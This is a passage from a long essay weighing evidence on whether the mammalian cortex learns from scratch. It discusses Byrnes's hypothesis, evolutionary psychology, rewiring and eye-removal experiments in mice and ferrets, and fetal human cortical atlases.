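Even if Marcus and his co-authors are right about the building blocks, the cortex could still learn from scratch. A circuit specialised for holding information in mind might be useless until learning had determined what to put in it. Their view conflicts with learning from scratch only if some blocks are useful before any learning. Marcus seems to believe this, since he says genes produce a fairly sophisticated "rough draft" of the brain. He cites a study by Thomas Südhof of mice that lacked a gene called munc-18, which left their neurons unable to signal across synapses before birth. The mice died at birth, but the organisation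 of their brains looked normal. This is good evidence that genes can lay out a brain without much help from neural activity, though a brain with a normal layout might still produce useless output.

Adam Marblestone later moved closer to Byrnes's position. In Marblestone and Karnofsky (2016), *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*, he distinguishes three things that cortical areas might share. They might all process data in the same way at any given moment, share only a learning rule, or share only a way of communicating with each other. He thought the first was the least plausible and the last the most plausible. But he was also working on an essay that departed from the 2014 paper by proposing that the brain has at least one powerful, fairly generic learning method and trains its networks with many different cost functions, which measure the errors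 that learning should reduce. Genes would then make areas differ mainly in what they are trained to learn, and a cortex like that could easily learn from scratch.

### Evolved modules

Evolutionary psychologists make a stronger claim about what is innate. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) argue that natural selection has given everybody specialised circuits for the problems our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced, and that these circuits supply certain concepts and motives. They reject the idea that people have only a few general abilities, such as "learning" or "intelligence", and get all their ideas from their surroundings. They agree with the psychologist William James that humans behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts.

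A year later, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) explained in *Origins of domain specificity* why selection should favour such circuits. Specialised mechanisms usually outperform a general one because they don't have to compromise between tasks. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard but dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, so if it heard only a general call for "danger", it wouldn't know which to do.

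Cosmides and Tooby also argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could never have evolved. A general learner needs to know what counts as a mistake, and this varies from one part of life to another. For example, avoiding sex with close relatives helps a person's genes to spread, but failing to help them does the opposite. Some links between behaviour and reproductive success also emerge only over many generations, so no individual could learn them. And there are far too many possible actions for a learner without guidance to try them all.

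Byrnes can accept most of this. Cosmides and Tooby are arguing about the whole mind, and his theory doesn't say that all of it consists of general learners. The Steering Subsystem can supply a different innate standard for each part of life, including standards that no individual could discover alone. Marblestone's varied cost functions would do much the same. The point about the number of possible actions is harder for Byrnes to answer, because a learner can use rewards to judge outcomes but not to work out where to look for good ones. He has to rely on the learning rules and architecture to narrow the search. His hypothesis allows that, but it's an open question whether they could narrow it enough for an animal with limited experience.

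The argument therefore applies to the cortex only if the specialised mechanisms are in the cortex. Cannell defines evolved modularity as the claim that particular cortical regions depend on complex innate circuits for particular tasks. This claim contradicts learning from scratch if those circuits work before any learning, and it contradicts uniformity if they run different algorithms. Evolutionary pretraining contradicts only learning from scratch, because every area could run the same algorithm but start with different, useful weights.

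Byrnes expects Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He expects the same of Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist from a different school. Byrnes is enthusiastic about evolutionary psychology as a subject, but thinks its current practitioners work within a mistaken framework.

### Why selection might supply a head start

There is also an evolutionary argument that doesn't depend on any particular module. Zador imagines two species that are equally capable as adults. Members of species X are born with 98% of their adult performance, while members of species Y are born with only 50% and need a month of learning to catch up. Other things being equal, X will outcompete Y, because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. Marcus similarly argues that evolution will favor any way of wiring an ability in advance, even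 partly. Mammals have had a neocortex for at least 100 million years, so if genes could give it useful starting weights, we might expect them to have done so by now.

Zador acknowledges that learning may produce adults that perform better, especially when conditions change within a lifetime. An animal that eats fruit might innately look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Selection should therefore favour innate knowledge mainly about things that stay the same for many generations, such as the edges of objects.

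The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Zador's percentages describe whole animals, and a capable brainstem may already let a newborn do most of what it needs to do. A head start in the cortex would then add less than the percentages suggest. This weakens the argument, but the head start would probably still add something.

A more serious problem is that a head start can lie in a network's design rather than its starting weights. In the comments on Byrnes's post, the commenter who had asked about edges argued that a brain could not feasibly learn everything from scratch in practice. Byrnes had given the example of a convolutional network he had run on his laptop. The commenter pointed out that engineers developed this design because networks with every unit connected to every other were poor at learning to classify images. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small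 patch of the picture, and the same weights apply to every patch, so the network favours local patterns that could appear anywhere. Byrnes replied that convolutional networks also start with random weights, so they show how a system can learn from scratch and still have a strong innate prior.

The commenter agreed that this was possible in principle, but was not convinced that real brains keep their innate information out of the weights. The head-start argument makes it likely that the cortex has strong innate priors, but does not show where they are. To show that some are in the initial weights, its supporters would need an example of something useful that genes could encode in the weights and that a suitable architecture and learning rule could not provide almost as fast.

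The commenter also doubted that a brain has "initial" weights. Developing neurons form connections, fire, strengthen some connections and prune others during the same period, so there may be no moment at which construction ends and learning begins. Byrnes asked instead whether a program that did everything useful that the cortex does, and for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The commenter thought it might, although it could take longer to train without the shortcuts evolution had provided. If such a program is possible, that would be enough to support many of Byrnes's conclusions about AGI, since engineers could leave the shortcuts out. But this claim is weaker than his hypothesis about the brain, because it could be true even if the real cortex has a genetic head start.

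### What neuroscientists think

It is hard to tell which of these views most neuroscientists hold. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes cortical uniformity as a popular idea in the field. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had the impression that the idea had limited mainstream support. Marblestone told him that the question was open, and that nobody yet had detailed wiring maps of different cortical areas that could settle it.

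Two researchers later sent three questions to 135 neuroscientists, all invited speakers at conferences in 2019 and 2021, and received six replies. Each question offered a choice between two extreme positions. Three respondents thought each section of the cortex has its own set of building blocks, and one thought a few simple structures repeat throughout. Four thought genes directly specify only the location, size and general connections of each area, while one thought they also specify how it processes information. All six said that even a rough understanding of the cortex would require studying every area in detail, which is nearly the opposite of what Byrnes expects.

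The organisers did not consider the sample representative, and six replies can't show what the other 129 think. One respondent complained that two of the questions did not allow for the view that areas take shape through development and plasticity together. None of the questions was about whether any part of the cortex does something useful before it learns, so even a full set of answers would not have shown how many neuroscientists believe that the cortex learns from scratch.

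## Which findings would count against learning from scratch

The protomap and protocortex hypotheses are about whether genes or input set an area's identity. Whether the area starts with useful weights is a separate question, so there are four possible combinations. The table shows what experimenters would see under each combination if they recorded from a patch of cortex before it had learned anything, or rewired it to receive signals from a different sense.

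| | Starting weights useless | Starting weights useful |
|---|---|---|
| Genes set the area's identity | Output before learning is no better than chance. A rewired patch keeps its original cell layout but can learn from the new signals. | The patch responds usefully the first time its normal signals arrive. A rewired patch at first treats the new signals like the old ones. |
| Input sets the area's identity | Output before learning is no better than chance. A rewired patch takes on its new role gradually, and what it learns depends on what the new signals contain. | Useful circuits appear soon after the fibres arrive. A rewired patch builds the standard circuits for its new role even if the signals carry no useful pattern. |

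Rewiring experiments help researchers choose between the rows. The ferret experiments mainly support the lower one, although the rewired auditory cortex kept some of its original properties. But they can't distinguish between the columns, because the auditory cortex might have learned to process vision from the signals it received, or the visual fibres might have switched on a genetic program for building visual circuits.

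Zhu raised the second possibility by comparing the cortex to stem cells. The chemical signal that turns a stem cell into muscle only selects one of the programs already in the genome, and contains no instructions for building muscle. In the cortex, a molecule on the incoming fibres or a characteristic rhythm of firing could select a program in the same way.

This explanation can even account for blind people reading Braille with their visual cortex. Braille arrives through touch, so it might switch on a program for touch there. Skills with no evolutionary history are harder to explain this way. No genome contains a program for judging Go positions, so a Go player would have to rely on a complicated mixture of abilities that evolved for other things. That could be true, but it doesn't predict much.

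A better way to separate the columns is to change the content of the signals but keep their source the same. Roy, Christie and colleagues (2018), in *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development*, explain that biologists call experience instructive if its content shapes the result, and permissive if it merely allows an already established process to finish. The clearest test uses a pattern that no ancestor could have seen, because genes can't have been selected to handle it. *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset of sensory experience* reports such a test in ferrets. Their visual neurons became tuned to a strange kind of motion if the animals had never seen anything before, but not if they had already had a few days of vision.

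Finding that visual experience plays only a permissive role after the eyes open wouldn't refute learning from scratch, because the neurons might have learned their preferences earlier, from spontaneous activity. Deprivation experiments are ambiguous too. Cats that see only horizontal edges when young can't make out vertical ones later, which Zhu takes as a sign of general-purpose learning. But the cats could also have been born with a detector for vertical edges and lost it through disuse.

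### When learning begins

All this assumes that there are starting weights to examine. Jan, a commenter on Byrnes's post, doubted this and asked when a brain is "initialized". Jan's suggestions included the formation of the neural tube (the embryonic structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord), the first synapses, the end of pruning, birth and, jokingly, graduation from college.

Whether a finding counts against learning from scratch depends heavily on the date chosen as the starting point. Before the first synapses form, the cortex cannot produce useful output, so the hypothesis is trivially true. Wiring and learning then overlap, and by birth a human cortex has already had months of activity to learn from.

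It may be better to define the starting weights by what causes them, as the connection strengths an animal would have if its neurons grew normally but activity never altered a connection. The mice without munc-18 come fairly close to this, but their neurons can't signal, so they have no output to test. Ideally, experimenters would block learning until the brain had grown, then lift the block and see what the cortex did first.

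In practice, blocking activity prevents learning but also damages developing neurons, which need activity to branch and prune properly. A cortex that worked well after such a block would be strong evidence against learning from scratch, but if it worked poorly, the cause might be this damage rather than the lack of learning.

Jan also suspected that the weights don't start out random, and pointed to work on neurons descended from the same parent cell. Byrnes's definition allows this, because it requires only that the output start out useless to the animal, and a regular arrangement of connections can be as useless as a random one.

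### What clean weights would buy

Jan's other objection was that it hardly matters where innate information starts, because it can get into the weights very quickly. In an imaginary extreme case, the first step of a learning rule writes in the adult values. More realistically, an engineer can turn a fully connected network into something like a convolutional one by setting many of its connections to zero, so a fact about the architecture is also a fact about the weights. Jan couldn't see what anyone gained by assuming that the weights contained no innate bias.

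Byrnes had replied that convolutional networks still start with random weights, and this distinction matters. Suppose an engineer trains the same convolutional network twice, from different random weights. Both copies will probably learn to detect edges, because the architecture favours local patterns, but the unit that detects vertical edges in one copy may detect something else in the other. To attach a reflex to the vertical-edge detector, the engineer would have to find it after training. Jan's imaginary rule would put the same values in the same places every time, so a designer could attach the reflex in advance.

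Both networks arguably learn from scratch by Byrnes's definition. But he also argues that the genome can't connect a drive to a concept whose location isn't predictable, and this argument about motivation applies only to the first network.

Byrnes tried to avoid the question of dates by making the test whether code that did the cortex's job might look like a learning-from-scratch program. He argued that a good explanation of how the cortex learns language would be about algorithms and would not need to mention synapses. Engineers could then use the explanation to write a program that would need no more data than the cortex and would make the same kinds of mistakes.

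Jan replied that this was now an argument in cognitive science, which requires a different kind of support. Byrnes would have to propose an abstract system, show that it can do what the mind does, and then match its parts to parts of the brain. Jan thought Byrnes had skipped the second step.

Byrnes's test is also too easy to pass as he worded it, because such a program might exist even if the real cortex had a genetic head start. The requirement that it need no more data is much more demanding. If programs with random starting weights always needed far more experience than an animal to learn the same skill, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. The evidence would be fairly weak for now because, as Byrnes pointed out to Jan, people have thought of only a tiny fraction of possible learning algorithms.

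### Whether the hypothesis can fail

Byrnes allows learning rules, architecture and hyperparameters to be innate. When Jan brought up differences between cortical regions, Byrnes said he was inclined to count the thickness of the layers as a hyperparameter, even where a layer is missing. If he can count every innate difference as a hyperparameter, no finding could refute the learning-from-scratch hypothesis.

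In this case his answer is reasonable, since a thicker layer doesn't recognise anything by itself. Calling a setting a "hyperparameter" becomes an evasion when the setting determines what the area will end up representing. A learning rate doesn't determine this, because the same network will learn something else from different data. But if an area's "hyperparameters" were so detailed that it ended up detecting snakes whatever the animal saw, they would really be weights. Changing the data is therefore also a good way to check whether a setting is really a hyperparameter.

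Byrnes can also attribute a behaviour that seems to contradict his view to a different part of the brain. In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024), he discusses an experiment by Justin Wood and colleagues on newly hatched chicks. For four days, four chicks repeatedly saw a virtual object go behind a screen and turn up there when the screen was lowered. Four others saw it turn up behind a different screen. All eight were then tested with an object that went behind one of two screens and stayed there. Every chick spent more time near the correct screen, at least for the first 15 to 30 seconds, and the two groups didn't differ. Even the chicks that had seen thousands of examples to the contrary seem to have expected hidden objects to stay put.

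Byrnes considers three explanations. The chicks' learning algorithm might be strongly biased towards this expectation, or it might have trained on spontaneous activity in the egg. He favours the third, which involves no learning and in which the brainstem might keep an estimate, for each part of the visual field, of whether something worth approaching is there. Supporters of innate cortical knowledge could offer a fourth explanation, and we can't tell which is right from the chicks' behaviour alone. It would help to silence a chick's equivalent of the cortex and see whether the chick still waited by the right screen.

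Smell provides a riskier test. Many animals avoid the odour of a predator they have never met. If the Learning Subsystem learns from scratch, some pathway must carry odour signals from the nose to the hypothalamus or brainstem without passing through that subsystem. Vision and taste have such pathways, but Byrnes had trouble finding one for smell (*I’m confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*, 2023). Signals from the nose first reach the olfactory bulb, and only one paper he found, a study of rats, mentioned a direct connection from there to the hypothalamus. That connection probably had to do with hunger.

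He gave a 50% chance that direct connections to the hypothalamus or brainstem exist and a 60% chance that, after more reading, he would move the medial amygdala into the Steering Subsystem, though both could be true. He later found a second report of a direct connection and another promising route, but still called himself "mildly confused" in *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025).

The hypothesis can be tested, because it implies an anatomical claim that could turn out to be false. But the 60% figure shows how Byrnes might adjust if that claim were false. He also suggested that some areas resembling the striatum might start as simple relays, which pass each input to a matching output until learning changes them. A relay that passed on the smell of a fox and so triggered an escape would be useful before any learning, which his definition of learning from scratch rules out.

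The cortical amygdala, a small region that receives signals from the olfactory bulb, may be the counterexample he was worried about. *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour* (2014) reported that mice need this pathway for their innate reactions to odours. In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (2026), Howe, Chan and colleagues used light to activate different parts of the region. Mice moved away when the front was active and approached when the rear was. Their innate attraction to one odour also depended on the neurons that run from the region to the nucleus accumbens. It isn't yet clear how the region sorts odours, since the activity of 345 recorded neurons showed which odour was present but not whether it was attractive.

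Byrnes could move the region into the Steering Subsystem. Howe and colleagues suggest that it may be a transition between different kinds of tissue, and cells in its front part resemble those of the medial amygdala. The move would be harder to justify for the rear part, whose cells resemble those of the olfactory cortex. The nucleus accumbens, which the attraction pathway targets, is also in the Learning Subsystem.

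Byrnes could also treat the whole region as an exception. He says minor exceptions wouldn't surprise him, and this one occupies about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. Making this exception would leave most of his theory intact, but if he keeps making exceptions after seeing the results, the theory becomes harder to test. He could avoid this by specifying in advance which cell types or connections put a region in the Learning Subsystem.

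### Learning in the womb

Byrnes counts learning before birth as learning from scratch. A fetus can learn from sounds, signals inside its body and its own movements. It may also learn from retinal waves, bursts of activity that spread across the retina before the eyes work. Byrnes suggests that these could serve as "fake sensory data". But genes set the rules by which the fetus's cells produce these waves, so a critic could say that the genes are still specifying the cortex, just indirectly.

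Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, modeled how this might work. They generated patterns on a grid where a random fraction of the points were available to become active. Activity started in one place and spread to an available point only if enough nearby points were already active. Three numbers controlled the process: the fraction of available points, the distance that counted as nearby, and the number of active points required.

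They then cut thousands of small patches from these patterns and ran independent component analysis on them, a standard method for describing data as a mixture of independent features. The resulting features looked like short edges at particular angles, similar to those that V1 neurons respond to. The same method finds similar features in photographs of natural scenes. In principle, then, genes can build a simple pattern generator and a learning rule instead of specifying an edge detector directly, and the animal can keep using the rule after its eyes open. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* (Behpour, Field and Albert, 2021) extends the idea to patterns that arise in the thalamus and in V1 itself.

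The model doesn't show that real brains do this, and Albert and colleagues accept that molecular signals must set up some of the wiring first. If brains work this way, edge detectors are learned under Byrnes's definition but also innate in the ordinary sense, like the song of his imaginary bird.

Which description is more useful depends on the question. If we want to know how much a newborn's visual cortex can already do, it makes little difference whether genes wired it directly or trained it with waves. But for Byrnes's argument about motivation, training with waves resembles other learning, because it doesn't determine in advance which neuron in a small patch will detect which edge. A simple generator also limits what the cortex can learn from the waves, since three numbers may be enough to describe edges but not a snake.

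### Observations that would count against it

Byrnes asks three questions about any impressive ability in a newborn: whether the finding is sound, whether the infant could have learned the ability, and which part of the brain produces it. For example, newborns stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, which casts doubt on the claim in many books that they copy adults who stick out their tongues. By the age of three months, an infant has been awake for about four million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn.

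A convincing counterexample would therefore need two interventions on the same animal. Experimenters would first prevent the relevant learning by removing or scrambling both spontaneous activity and sensory experience. They would then find something useful that the animal could still do, and show that it stopped doing it when they silenced a particular patch of cortex.

Recordings of what cortical neurons respond to are weaker evidence. A neuron that responds to vertical edges doesn't help the animal until other neurons can use its signals, so a cortex with such neurons could still count as learning from scratch. But Byrnes shouldn't rely much on this technicality, because a cortex that already has edge detectors has less left to learn, which is what people mean by evolutionary pretraining. If the detectors formed without any patterned activity, genes would have supplied useful starting weights.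 The existing evidence on this conflicts. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* cites a mouse study in which blocking spontaneous activity didn't reduce neurons' preference for particular angles, while *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* cites work in which removing both spontaneous and visual activity disrupted the adult map.

Researchers could also compare inbred mice, which are almost genetically identical. If the neurons in a tiny patch of cortex had the same connections and responded most to the same stimuli in every mouse, in more detail than sensory maps can explain, Byrnes would have to give up the claim that local wiring is random. That result alone wouldn't refute learning from scratch, but it would remove one of his main reasons for believing it.

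The most damaging discovery would be an innate connection from particular cortical neurons to the hypothalamus or brainstem that worked before the cortex had learned anything. For example, some cortical neurons might respond to faces the first time an animal saw one, and their signals might make it approach. Genes would then have fixed both what those neurons detect and what the animal does in response. If the connection began to work only after the neurons had learned to recognise faces, the cortex could still have learned from scratch. But the genome would have had to encode in advance where a learned concept would end up, which Byrnes assumes is impossible in his argument about motivation.

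## What makes one cortical area differ from another

A cortex that never receives fibres from the thalamus still develops some regional differences. Miyashita-Lin, Hevner and colleagues (1999), in *Early neocortical regionalization in the absence of thalamic innervation*, studied mice whose thalamic fibres don't reach the cortex because a mutation in the gene Gbx-2 severely disrupts the thalamus. Four genes that are normally active in only some regions of the cortex still showed their usual pattern in these mice.

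Young cortex can nevertheless take on the features of a different area. In 1991 O'Leary and Bradley Schlaggar moved pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch area of newborn rats. Thalamic fibres carrying signals from the whiskers grew into the transplants. The transplants then developed barrels, which are clusters of cells that each correspond to one whisker and normally occur only in touch cortex.

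The two results are compatible, because a piece of cortex can carry a label for its original position and still develop differently somewhere else. According to *Molecular regionalization of the neocortex is disrupted in Fgf8 hypomorphic mutants*, transplants of cortex from mice with a visible marker for the touch area also showed that cortex has some information about its position from an early stage. Several regional genes keep their pattern in mice with a mutation in Mash1, another gene whose loss deprives the cortex of thalamic input.

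Both classic results are evidence about architecture. Two of the four genes in the Gbx-2 study produce molecules that help cells stick together or guide growing fibres, and barrels are an arrangement of cells and fibres. Neither experiment tested whether the cortex could do anything useful before learning, so neither is direct evidence about the initial weights.

### Dividing the visual cortex

V1 sends signals to neighbouring higher-order visual areas. By 2013, biologists had concluded that genes active in the parent cells determine where V1 will form, but they didn't know what makes V1 different from these neighbours. In *Geniculocortical input drives genetic distinctions between primary and higher-order visual areas*, Chou, Babot and colleagues used genetic methods in mice to remove the fibres that run from the visual part of the thalamus to the cortex. According to Medical Xpress (2013),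 the mice lost these fibres only after early cortical development was complete.

In normal mice, some genes are active in V1 but not in the higher-order areas, and others show the reverse pattern. Without the thalamic fibres, these differences did not develop. O'Leary, the senior author, concluded that "genes only create a rough lay-out of cortical areas". On his account, genes mark out one broad visual field, and thalamic input then divides it. He had proposed a less specific version of this view in 1989.

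Genes also affect how large the areas become. Zembrzycki, Stocker and colleagues (2015) increased the activity of the gene Emx2 in some mice and removed it in others (*Genetic mechanisms control the linear scaling between related cortical primary and higher order sensory areas*). This changed the size of V1 in opposite directions, and the higher-order visual areas changed size in proportion. This resembles changing the size of a layer in an artificial network, a hyperparameter that contains no information about what the network will see.

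The findings of Chou and colleagues are harder to classify. The genes that distinguish V1 from its neighbours could affect which cells it contains, how they connect or how quickly the connections change, so they may influence both architecture and hyperparameters. The experiment also doesn't show how the fibres have their effect. They might release or display molecules that change the cortical cells, or they might have to fire, and removing the fibres removes both the molecules and the firing.

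### Removing the eyes

Removing an animal's eyes reduces the signals but leaves the fibres in place. In *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024) did this in newborn mice and then examined the whole cortex. Their co-author Zador had argued that animals start life with highly structured wiring.

The researchers used BARseq, which measures the activity of selected genes in individual cells without removing the cells from a slice of brain. By measuring 104 genes, they sorted neurons into types and recorded where each type occurred. They mapped 10.3 million cells across nine mice, including about 4.2 million neurons in the cortex.

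Most areas share the same nine broad types of excitatory neuron. Finer types also span several areas, typically 6 to 12 of the 37 examined in the first brain the team mapped. The mixture of types changes at the borders between areas. A computer program given only the proportions of fine types in a small block of tissue identified the correct area 69% of the time, compared with 8% with shuffled data. Areas with similar mixtures also tended to be strongly connected to each other.

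On this evidence, a mouse's cortical areas contain the same types of neurons in different proportions. The closest equivalent in an artificial network is a set of hyperparameters that determine how many units of each kind a layer contains. We can infer little about the initial weights from these proportions, because neurons of the same type can have very different connections.

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues removed both eyes from four mice one day after birth. Four littermates had a sham operation and served as controls. The researchers collected all eight brains at 28 days.

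Losing the eyes changed the mixture of cell types in the visual areas, but it created no new types, and no fine type became much rarer or more common across the brain as a whole. In V1, 16 fine types changed their share of the population. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from a block's mixture whether the block came from an eyeless mouse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 in V1 and 0.70 and 0.66 in two of the higher-order visual areas. In most other areas it did no better than chance.

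These changes made V1 more like its neighbours. On a similar scale, its resemblance to one higher-order area rose from 0.76 to 0.85, and to another from 0.83 to 0.89. V1 in the eyeless mice was still easy to recognise, matching V1 in normal mice with a score of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the controls. Mice kept in the dark during the period when their visual cortex is most sensitive to experience had previously shown a similar but narrower change, mainly in the upper layers, whereas removing the eyes affected neurons in every layer that contains the relevant broad types.

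Liz Dueweke of the Allen Institute describes research showing that new types of brain cell continue to appear well after birth, especially around the time when an animal's eyes open. She suggests that experience may therefore shape brain development more than scientists had realised. But the eyeless mice ended up with all the cortical cell types that Chen and colleagues could detect in the controls, though the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed small differences in gene activity. At least at that level of detail, the types don't seem to need signals from the eyes, even if many of them appear when those signals change.

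They combine their result with that of Chou and colleagues into a two-step model. The physical connection from the thalamus makes V1 distinct from the higher-order areas, and activity from the eyes then sharpens the mixture of cells in all of them. This is plausible, but the first step could still depend partly on firing, because the two experiments differ in more than the presence of the fibres. The thalamus can generate its own activity, so removing the eyes doesn't silence the fibres, and the eyes might also have had some influence before the operation.

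The experiment suggests that the proportions of cell types in V1 depend partly on input, so they are not quite like hyperparameters, which are usually set before training. But depending on input doesn't make them learned content. An engineer could write a rule that enlarged a layer whenever it received a lot of input, and the layer's size would then vary with experience without representing anything. A sharper test would change the content of the visual input instead of removing it, and check whether the proportions still changed.

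### Did V1 shrink?

Two years later, *TissueFormer* (Benjamin and Zador, 2026) analysed the same eight brains with a new artificial neural network that predicts which of 42 areas a group of neighbouring cells belongs to. The grouping matters because a single cell gives little information about its area. Six methods that used one cell at a time were right only 20% to 31% of the time. With a large enough group, TissueFormer was right more than 60% of the time in brains it had not trained on.

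Benjamin and Zador trained the network on the four control brains and used it to map the eyeless ones. The predicted area of V1 averaged 7.1 square millimetres in the eyeless mice, about a fifth less than the 9.0 in the controls. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) even with only four pairs of littermates.

This seems to conflict with the earlier paper. Chen and colleagues looked for signs that the border of V1 had moved and found none. If V1 had simply lost territory to its neighbours, the unusual blocks should have been concentrated along its edge. Instead they occurred throughout V1, and those that had become more like a neighbouring area were most common near the centre.

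The two results can both be correct because TissueFormer measures V1 by its mixture of cells. The network learned what each area looks like in normal mice, and it has to assign every patch of tissue to one of those areas. Suppose that losing the eyes makes the whole of V1 slightly more like its neighbours. Patches in the middle would still look most like V1, but some patches that were already ambiguous would now look more like a neighbouring area. The network would label them as that area, so V1 would shrink on the map even though no border had moved.

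V1 might also really have shrunk. Chen and colleagues assigned blocks to areas by fitting each brain to a standard atlas, an average of more than a thousand mice that can't capture every individual difference. Benjamin and Zador found that the border between the touch and motor areas lay on opposite sides of the atlas line in two normal mice. In each mouse, the ratio of two cell types changed at the border their network had drawn, which suggests that the network can detect real variation. But this check used normal brains, in which each area has its usual mixture, so it doesn't show that the network can find the edge of an area whose mixture has changed.

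Researchers could settle this by locating the border in eyeless mice with a marker that doesn't depend on the mixture of cortical cells, such as the place where the fibres from the visual thalamus stop. Until then, 7.1 square millimetres is best read as the area that still has a normal V1 mixture. If V1 did lose territory, a hyperparameter as basic as the size of an area would depend on input as well as on genes such as Emx2.

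### A partial map in the human fetus

Experimenters can compare the genes active in different parts of donated human fetal tissue, although they can't cut thalamic fibres in human fetuses. In *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures*, Bhaduri, Sandoval-Espinosa and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for the second trimester of pregnancy, when most cortical neurons form. They analysed 387,141 individual cells from six parts of the neocortex, ranging from the prefrontal cortex at the front to V1 at the back.

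If the protomap hypothesis is right, radial glia, the cells that produce cortical neurons, should already differ between areas. Bhaduri and colleagues found that the activity of many genes in these cells did differ between areas. The clearest contrast was between the two ends of the cortex, the prefrontal cortex and V1, where some radial glia already had mutually exclusive patterns of gene activity. Cells from the areas in between were less distinct.

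However, the early differences formed only an incomplete map. Neurons had more specific area markers than their parent cells, and only a few markers stayed the same as a parent cell gave rise to a neuron. The markers also changed during the trimester and overlapped little with those of the adult brain. Bhaduri and colleagues concluded that there is a "partial early cortical protomap", which later influences refine as the protocortex hypothesis proposes.

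These data can't show that the early part of the map is independent of the thalamus. Thalamic fibres reach the human cortex by about weeks 12 to 14 of pregnancy, so they might already have affected the sampled cells. The dissections also relied on estimates of where each area would form. Even if we interpret the data as favourably as possible for the protomap hypothesis, the differences are in gene activity in cells that can't yet process signals. These differences might help to set up the architecture or the hyperparameters of the future areas, but the parent cells have no weights of their own.

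In *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025) located cells much more precisely than Bhaduri and colleagues, who had removed most of their cells from the tissue before analysing them and so lost information about which cells were neighbours. Qian and colleagues left the cells in place and used a microscope to identify the products of 300 genes. Their atlas covers more than 18 million cells from ten fetuses between weeks 15 and 34 of pregnancy.

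Across most of the cortex, the mix of neuron types changed gradually, without abrupt steps between areas. Of the 49 fine types of excitatory neuron tested, 22 became steadily more common towards either the front or the back. The six layers also appeared earlier than anatomists had thought. By week 22, the positions of different neuron types revealed all six, about three months before the layers become visible with ordinary stains.

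The exception was V1, which by week 20 had a sharp border with V2, the visual area next to it, even though the two still looked identical under an ordinary microscope. The border ran through every layer. Neuron types characteristic of V1 occurred in no other sampled area, while those characteristic of V2 were widespread. Qian and colleagues found the same border in further samples from weeks 20 and 21 but not in tissue from week 18, where the two areas differed only modestly. The exact week the border appears is uncertain because so few individuals were sampled.

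The border between V1 and V2 existed only among neurons that had reached their final positions. The parent cells beneath the two areas looked the same, and so did the neurons still travelling outwards. The V1 and V2 neurons must therefore have become different after they arrived, which is hard to explain if the parent cells alone set the map of areas.

This doesn't refute Bhaduri and colleagues, who mainly compared opposite ends of the cortex. Qian and colleagues also found that parent cells from V1 closely resembled those from V2 but not those from the prefrontal cortex. The parent cells could therefore already have a rough division between front and back, and the line between V1 and V2 could appear later, among the neurons.

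Thalamic fibres are the most likely cause of that boundary. They arrive several weeks before it appears and connect most densely to layer 4 of V1, where Qian and colleagues found unusually high activity in genes for building synapses. Synapses were denser in V1 than in V2 at week 20, but not at week 18. In macaques, damage to the fibres disrupts the normal cell layout of V1, and in rodents, loss of visual input makes V1 neurons become more like V2 neurons. These findings fit the results in mice, but the evidence from humans is limited to timing.

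The fibres could be delivering molecules or activity here too. Human eyes don't open until about week 26 of pregnancy, so the border can't depend on ordinary vision, but it could depend on spontaneous activity. Cadwell and colleagues estimate that this activity begins about 18 weeks after conception. That is about week 20 of pregnancy as doctors usually count it, so the border may appear at nearly the same time as the activity begins.

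The border again separates cell types, so the differences across it are mainly in hyperparameters. The early growth of synapses in V1 may be another hyperparameter, since it could determine when an area starts to learn, but it doesn't indicate which of the new synapses are strong. The differences in gene activity also change over time. The gene NPY clearly marks V1 at week 20, but its activity no longer distinguishes V1 in adults. Macaque fetuses have a similar border marked by the same gene, but Qian and colleagues didn't see the pattern in developing mice or ferrets. Experiments on how V1 forms in mice may therefore not apply to humans in every detail.

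### Matching the cortex to the thalamus

If thalamic fibres help to define an area, something must first guide the right fibres there. A preprint from November 2025, *A Thalamocortical Cell-Adhesion Code Primes Sensory Cortical Specification*, proposes that the cortex itself helps to guide them. It identifies genes whose activity differs between the primary touch area and V1 before thalamic fibres arrive. Many of these genes produce cell-adhesion molecules, which sit on the surface of a cell and stick to particular molecules on other cells. The genes are most active in layer 4, where most thalamic fibres end.

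The part of the thalamus that serves touch has a set of adhesion molecules similar to that of touch cortex, and the part that serves vision has a set similar to that of V1. The fibres from each part might therefore recognise their matching cortical area. *Combinatorial cell-adhesion and activity thalamo-cortical codes instruct cortical sensory modality arealization* (Guillamón Vivancos, 2026) appears to describe the same project. It reports that this adhesion code involves a family of molecules called teneurins, and that two genes that regulate others, Jarid2 and Rfx3, seem to control the code in touch cortex and V1 respectively.

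The researchers then disrupted activity in the thalamus. The adhesion code remained, but the cortex's spontaneous activity changed, as did the expression of a separate set of genes that distinguish the two areas after birth. The researchers conclude that the adhesion molecules first match each area to its fibres, and that patterned activity from the thalamus later refines the area's identity.

This is the most direct evidence so far that genes can specify architecture, because it concerns which part of the thalamus connects to which part of the cortex. But the evidence for the matching comes from comparing molecules and calculating which cells could bind to each other. It would be much stronger if researchers gave V1 the code for touch and touch fibres grew into it.

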